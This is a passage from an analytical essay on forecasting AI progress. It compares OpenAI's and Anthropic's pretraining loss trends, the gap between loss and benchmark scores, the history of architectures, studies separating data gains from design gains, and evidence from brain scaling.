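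The Capabilities Index gives another reason for caution. According to Epoch AI, it rises by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among others. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing thread begun in 2024, splits the scores by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. People credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that write code, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both, and that Anthropic adopted it later.

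Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't explain OpenAI's fall in pretraining loss. nostalgebraist's method is still useful. When one company overtakes another, the industry's record can change slope without an industry-wide cause, so a forecaster should test each company's models separately.

### Anthropic's losses

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's models back to 2023. They were measured on a different test set, so their levels can't be compared with OpenAI's, but they can show whether Anthropic's trend broke at the same time.

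| Period | Models | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.027 |
| June 2024 to April 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.016 |
| August to November 2026 | Three unreleased models | 0.238 to 0.225 | 0.052 |

The loss of Anthropic's released models fell by 0.013, to 0.237, between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Fable 5.2. That is faster than in the previous two years, but the speed-up was far smaller than OpenAI's. For released models, 机器之心 exaggerates when it describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. METR also sees a faster fall in 2026, though a less clear one than OpenAI's, and points out that Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

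Three months of data on unreleased models is too little to establish a rate, even though their loss appears to fall faster. Mixing them with released models would also create a false break in the trend. From Mythos Preview in April to the best internal model in November, the loss fell by 0.025, almost twice the fall among released models alone. The difference is partly because the internal model from August already had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later.

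Anthropic's curve counts against any explanation that should affect both companies equally, such as a general speed-up from AI research assistants. It fits gw's account better, since a company that didn't stall for two years would have nothing to catch up on. But two companies are too few to be sure, and they may use AI in their research to different degrees.

### What loss misses

Even a real break in the loss trend may not mean a break in ability. GPT-4o and o3 have losses of 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. The gap in loss is about one month of progress at OpenAI's earlier rate, while the gap in score is a year and seven months of progress at 14 points a year. o1 scored 142.5 with the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, 0.876, but scored 137, 12 points below o3.

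Claude models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, while their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

Ivanov estimated how much of this progress loss leaves out. He fitted a formula to his 19 models in which the score depends on the base model's loss and on the release date:

score = a − b × loss + 6.9 × years

Models with the same loss therefore gained 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came without any improvement in loss. Ivanov is not sure that the same share applies to the leading companies' models, which he could not test.

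This makes 2026 look odd, because OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, yet neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index, which Kinniment and colleagues use, shows a break at that time. OpenAI's score rose by 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3, when its loss didn't change, but by only 17 points a year between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, when its loss fell by 0.141.

On December 5, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note, which Techkoll summarizes. A model's results depend both on how well its base model predicts text and on how well it uses the tokens it writes while working on an answer. The indices capture both because they let models write as much as they need, while loss captures only how well the base model predicts text.

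Suppose that better use of tokens added 12 points to the index in 2025 and lower loss added 2, and that in 2026 they added 4 and 10. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, although loss improved much faster in the second. These invented figures show how a smooth total can hide a break in one of its parts. The weakness of this explanation is that it needs a coincidence, with gains from better token use slowing at about the time that loss began to improve faster. METR publishes such notes with less review than its reports, and the researchers offer this explanation only as a possibility.

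Researchers could test for a break in the trend by making models answer without writing out any reasoning. Scores should then depend more on the base model and show a break in early 2026. According to 机器之心, OpenAI reports that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls, which is consistent with this.

### Two years on each line

The choice of slope affects a forecast much more than it affects a description of the past. The table projects the loss two years ahead from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 in November 2026. It also gives the date when the loss would reach 0.70, the upper end of the range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities.

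| Assumption | Fall per year | Loss in November 2028 | Typical probability of the correct token | Date of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump, then the earlier slope | 0.022 | 0.72 | 49% | August 2029 |
| The average rate since GPT-3.5 | 0.057 | 0.65 | 52% | December 2027 |
| The slope since February 2026 | 0.156 | 0.45 | 64% | April 2027 |

The highest and lowest losses differ by 0.27, more than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Uncertainty about the steep slope adds nearly as much. If it is 4 to 10 times the earlier slope, the loss in November 2028 could range from 0.59 to 0.32.

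Extending the pre-2026 line gives 0.82 for November 2028. GPT-6.2 Astra has already beaten that figure by a wide margin, so even a forecaster who doubts the new slope needs to adjust it somewhat. The steep line can't hold for long either, because it would reach zero in late 2031 and no model can predict text perfectly.

The average since GPT-3.5 is the best starting point for a two-year forecast, because it includes both the stall and the recovery. The steep slope is a reasonable guide for a few months, since OpenAI's internal model is already at 0.732.

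### Data that would decide

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of time. This would be the most useful chart for telling whether larger runs or better methods explain the fall in 2026. Larger runs would explain it if all the models lay on one smooth curve, and better methods would if the newer models had much lower losses than older ones trained with the same compute. OpenAI could separate the two effects further by retraining small and medium-sized networks with its methods from 2024, 2025 and 2026. This would also show how much the benefit of each method depends on the size of the run.

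The dates of the training runs would help too, because release dates can bunch together models that the company trained far apart. Measuring loss per character would remove the effect of the tokenizer. To measure AI's contribution, outsiders would need records of which improvements AI found and how long comparable work used to take, and companies rarely publish these.

The next few models will also help test the trend, even without any of this. A model released in May 2027 should have a loss of about 0.68 if the steep slope continues, 0.73 at the average rate since GPT-3.5, and 0.75 at the earlier slope. The present internal model already has a loss of about 0.73, so only a loss well below that would be new evidence for the steep slope.

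## Judge whether a change of architecture would void the forecast

A new kind of network can break a trend, just as a larger training run can. Nearly all the recent data on loss and performance come from transformers. A forecaster who extends those trends assumes that transformers will keep improving as before, or that whatever replaces them will follow the same trend.

In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge lists what has to work before larger networks reliably do better:

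- a training objective that never stops rewarding better predictions
- data that still contain finer and rarer patterns to learn
- an architecture that can represent those patterns and stays numerically stable as it grows
- an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, that keeps lowering the loss
- hardware and software that can run the whole job.

A scaling law holds only while all five are in place, and it covers only the loss on one kind of data. Developers use "scaling" more loosely. Since GPT-3 they have scaled up parameters, then the amount and quality of training text, then reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning. A trend in test scores can look smooth even if developers changed what they were scaling several times.

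### Fifteen years of new designs

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalls that around 2011 the field lacked ideas more than computers, and that he wouldn't have known what to do with a machine ten times as large. Convolutional networks running on graphics chips changed that. One won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and training compute began to grow much faster at about the same time.

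Deep networks were still hard to train. Training sends a correction back through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. After 100 layers, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the correction to 0.003% of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 grows it almost 14,000-fold. Residual connections, introduced in 2015, eased this problem by having each layer add its result to a running total instead of replacing the total.

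Recurrent networks, then the usual choice for text, had the same problem along the length of the text. An LSTM reads one token after another, so the correction has to travel back through every token. The LSTM also has to fit everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. In the transformer, introduced in 2017, attention links each token directly to all the earlier ones, and a chip can process a whole training text at once. The parameter counts of language models began to surge about a year later.

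The basic design has changed little since. Skarupke's *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (2026) finds that open models are still stacks of the same three components, although developers have altered almost every detail. Even reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, are transformers trained differently.

| Change | What happened to measured trends |
|---|---|
| Convolutional networks on graphics chips, 2012 | Training compute grew much faster |
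| Transformer, 2017 | Parameter counts grew much faster, and loss fell faster with compute |
| More text per parameter, 2022 | Parameter counts stopped rising for a while |
| Mixtures of experts, widespread by 2025 | Total parameters rose again, while active parameters stayed low |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, 2024 | Test scores and time horizons rose faster, but pretraining loss hardly moved |

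The dates match, though that alone doesn't prove what caused each change. The table also shows that a forecast can fail without a new architecture. Anyone who extended the trend in parameter counts in 2021 was wrong within a year because developers chose to train on more text instead. Reinforcement learning made forecasts of performance wrong but didn't affect forecasts of loss.

### New designs that keep a trend going

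Millidge argues in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever would stop larger networks from improving, and that small reductions in loss are a side effect.

Long texts are an example. To write each new token, a transformer reads stored data about all the earlier ones, and chips are slow at reading memory. Versions of attention that store less data let models handle hundreds of thousands of tokens instead of thousands. Computation then became the obstacle, because attention over ten times as much text takes 100 times as much computation. Sparse attention reads only selected tokens, but a smaller attention operation has to select them, so the computation still grows with the square of the length. Millidge expects sparse attention to postpone the problem until texts exceed 10 million tokens.

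Mixtures of experts removed a different obstacle, the computation needed to use every parameter on every token. Millidge puts the largest dense models at hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest mixtures of experts at about 10 trillion.

If Millidge is right, a trend stays steady only while researchers keep producing new designs. Most changes of architecture would then be no reason to abandon a forecast, and a long period without any would be more worrying.

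### Progress from data and progress from design

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much design matters. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an open recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

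At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. The sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a new recipe didn't need new data to work.

If the gains multiply, they come to 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the 3-fold a year in the corrected version of Cotra's model. One reason is that the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out the largest design change.

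A real case also suggests that data mattered more. Karpathy's small model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes roughly splits the saving into 8-fold from data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, and says he isn't an expert.

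### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked at the change that Patel and Han left out. They trained LSTMs, transformers close to the 2017 design and modern transformers on the same web text. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the floor.

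| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements between them save about the same proportion of compute at any size. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. To match a modern transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows as

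C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 3.4 above the floor and 29-fold at 2.5 above it.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They got a total gain over the LSTM of 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from the transformer, with network sizes chosen by the 2020 scaling law
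- 3.7-fold from the 2022 correction to that law
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted, including mixtures of experts.

Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues left out the effect of better data, which could account for it.

The total is very uncertain. It falls to 485-fold if the gap between the exponents is 25% smaller and rises to 35,860-fold if the gap is 25% larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also objects that the study extrapolates across five orders of magnitude of compute, over which the gap between designs might change.

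Even so, the finding weakens forecasts based on effective compute. These multiply growth in compute by growth from better methods, as if the second could continue without the first. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers with mixtures of experts. The methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, over which the gain is always twofold. Nobody in this example invents anything after the first year, so the 63% depends on growing budgets and would stop if they stopped growing.

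Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quantifies this using an older version of the same results. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months when measured at each year's larger compute budgets, but about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this to AI that automates its own research and concludes that a sudden supply of better algorithms may achieve little until there is enough compute to use them.

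Scale-dependence may also help explain why the rate Cotra borrowed in 2020 was too low. That rate was based on the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance, so it left out gains that appear only in large training runs.

### Why small experiments can mislead

A forecaster usually learns about a new architecture from small experiments, because large ones cost too much. Small experiments tend to understate the value of designs whose benefit grows with compute. Millidge gives the example of a step that keeps the numbers inside attention from growing too large. It makes almost no difference to the loss of a small model, but large training runs can become unstable without it.

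The ranking of designs can reverse as models grow. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures and found that the best one changed with scale. The 2025 survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* reports that some alternatives beat the plain transformer at particular sizes but improve less as they grow.

Differences between architectures come partly from their built-in assumptions. A convolutional network is built to treat a pattern the same way anywhere in an image, so it doesn't have to learn to do this. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that when training data were scarce, such networks resembled the primate visual system more closely than other architectures did, but that with enough data the differences mostly disappeared.

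Small experiments probably overstate the value of better data. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so removing junk from its training text helps it. A large model may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think their 3.7-fold figure leaves out the main achievement of model research, which was to make very large training runs possible.

Multiplying gains that were measured separately can also overstate their combined effect. The separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but when they combined the changes in one network, the improvement was 7.9-fold.

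### Larger brains and different brains

Evolution is the only other source of evidence on whether intelligence comes from size or design. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, from her research group, found that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with the same number of neurons, and that those neurons are divided between regions as expected. Only the number of neurons is exceptional, at about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

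Elephants show why it matters which neurons a forecaster counts. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in one African elephant, three times as many as a human has. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, and the cortex had only 5.6 billion, compared with 16.3 billion in humans. This fits the idea that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain.

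A pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a person. Either pilot whales are far more intelligent than anyone has shown, or the number of cortical neurons isn't enough to predict intelligence across different kinds of brain.

Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, take the second view. They divide mammals into four levels (rodents, primates, humans, and whales and dolphins) and argue that each has its own architecture for sending feedback signals through the brain. Their best evidence is that the volume of long-range wiring grows as the number of neurons to the power of 2.01 in rodents but only 1.08 in primates. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent would need about 100 times as much wiring and a primate about 12 times as much. They add that in one study of ten species, only human neurons had fewer of certain ion channels than their size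 predicts, which may save energy for communication.

These differences in structure are real, but they don't show that structure causes intelligence. Werbos and Wack explicitly rank only architectures, not cognition. The highest level in their ranking is the least understood, because nobody has recorded the brain activity of a whale or dolphin during complex behavior.

The two views are compatible if evolution changed the design between groups and then scaled it up within them. Primates got a better scaling exponent than rodents, much as transformers did compared with LSTMs, and people then got more neurons than other primates. Even among primates, larger brains aren't simply enlarged versions of smaller ones. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found that, across 14 primate species, larger brains followed the same rules but had sparser long-range connections. *Stereological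 estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements that put the prefrontal cortex at nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. A forecaster can therefore extend a trend within one family of designs with some confidence, but should expect a new slope in another family.

### Whether current designs lack something

Leading researchers disagree about whether AI needs another such change. The news site Transformer reports several of their positions in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks scaling language models alone will never produce human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, but gives a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are missing.

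The clearest weakness of current systems is that they need far more experience than people do to learn. The article's writer qualified for a driving test after 50 supervised hours, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as many. Waymo may not have needed all those miles, and a learner driver has already spent years moving around the world. But the gap in language data between people and models is about as large, so the difference is unlikely to be specific to driving.

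Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters before release, so what it learns in one task is lost unless it is saved in notes or remains in the model's context window. LeCun and David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, both want systems that learn by acting. The best evidence for this approach is Silver's AlphaZero, which beat a leading chess program without studying any human games, although chess, unlike most work, has exact rules and a clear winner.

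The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence that frozen parameters matter less than they seem to, at least for short tasks. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games with no change to its parameters. It did much worse when it couldn't keep its earlier reasoning, so it needed memory, but that memory could be text.

Longer texts might extend this to longer jobs. By Mordecki's estimates, 10 million tokens would hold between ten weeks and two years of a person's language, if a token counts as a word. Nobody has shown that a model can use that much text as well as an employee uses two years of experience, and an inability to learn would most likely show up here.

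LeCun also wants models that learn how the world works from video and action, and then use that knowledge to plan. The evidence on whether language models already do this is mixed. A small GPT trained only on lists of Othello moves developed an internal picture of the board. Another transformer gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York, but its internal map contained impossible streets.

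Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, makes the bolder claim that a language model alone can only recombine what it has stored and can't produce truly new ideas. His company's example was a strong, light and flexible sheet modeled on a butterfly's wing. When the news site Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar. Levent Alpöge also found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Lean's community certified it. That proof is much harder to reconcile with Cao's claim, even though Alpöge guided Claude part of the way.

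The case for current designs rests on their record, which is broader than any alternative's so far. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds world models, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. The doubters have identified real weaknesses in current designs, but they haven't shown that their own designs would fix them at scale. Current designs therefore look sufficient for much more progress on work that a computer can check, but the evidence favors the doubters on whether these designs can learn as efficiently as people.

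A missing idea could also bring human-level AI sooner than the trends suggest. Byrnes expects a later kind of AI that needs little training data and very little compute. If he is right, forecasts based on compute would give dates that are too late. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) suggests training extremely large networks on small, varied datasets, with unusually large changes to the parameters at each step. The brain looks more like such a network than like Chinchilla, since a person hears at most one word for every 100,000 synapses, while Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely", but anyone with the money could test it by training a network with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps.

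### A test for a new architecture

A forecaster can test a new design by training it and the old one at several amounts of compute, preferably spanning at least four orders of magnitude. Both need the same data and equally careful tuning. The gain at each point is the compute the old design needs to reach a given loss, divided by what the new one needs. Here are two invented designs:

| Compute | Gain from design A | Gain from design B |
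|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3× | 1.5× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 3× | 3× |
| 10²² FLOP | 3× | 6× |

Design A moves the old line without changing its slope. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold gain brings any compute threshold forward by eight months. But a forecast that includes threefold yearly progress in methods already accounts for something like design A, so adding it again would count the same gain twice.

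Design B changes the slope. Its gain doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute, so at 10²⁶ FLOP it would be 24-fold, equal to two years of growth in compute. The forecaster should fit a new line to design B alone and allow a wide margin of error, since 10²⁶ is far beyond the compute used in the tests. An experiment at 10²⁰ FLOP would have shown no difference between the designs, and one at 10¹⁸ would have led the forecaster to choose the wrong one.

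The forecaster also has to check that the measured quantity still predicts performance. For example, a line relating pretraining loss to ability in older models mispredicts the ability of reasoning models such as o3. Training compute would have a similar problem if a model kept learning after its release, because the total would never be final. Changing the slope can't fix these forecasts, so the forecaster has to start again with a different quantity.

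Most improvements will probably resemble design A. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* cites a review of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, where algorithms mostly improved in small steps along fairly smooth curves. But AI has had about three changes since 2011 that bent an important trend upwards, in 2012, 2017 and 2024. If such changes come at random, once every five years on average, the chance of having none is 67% over the next two years and 14% over the next ten.
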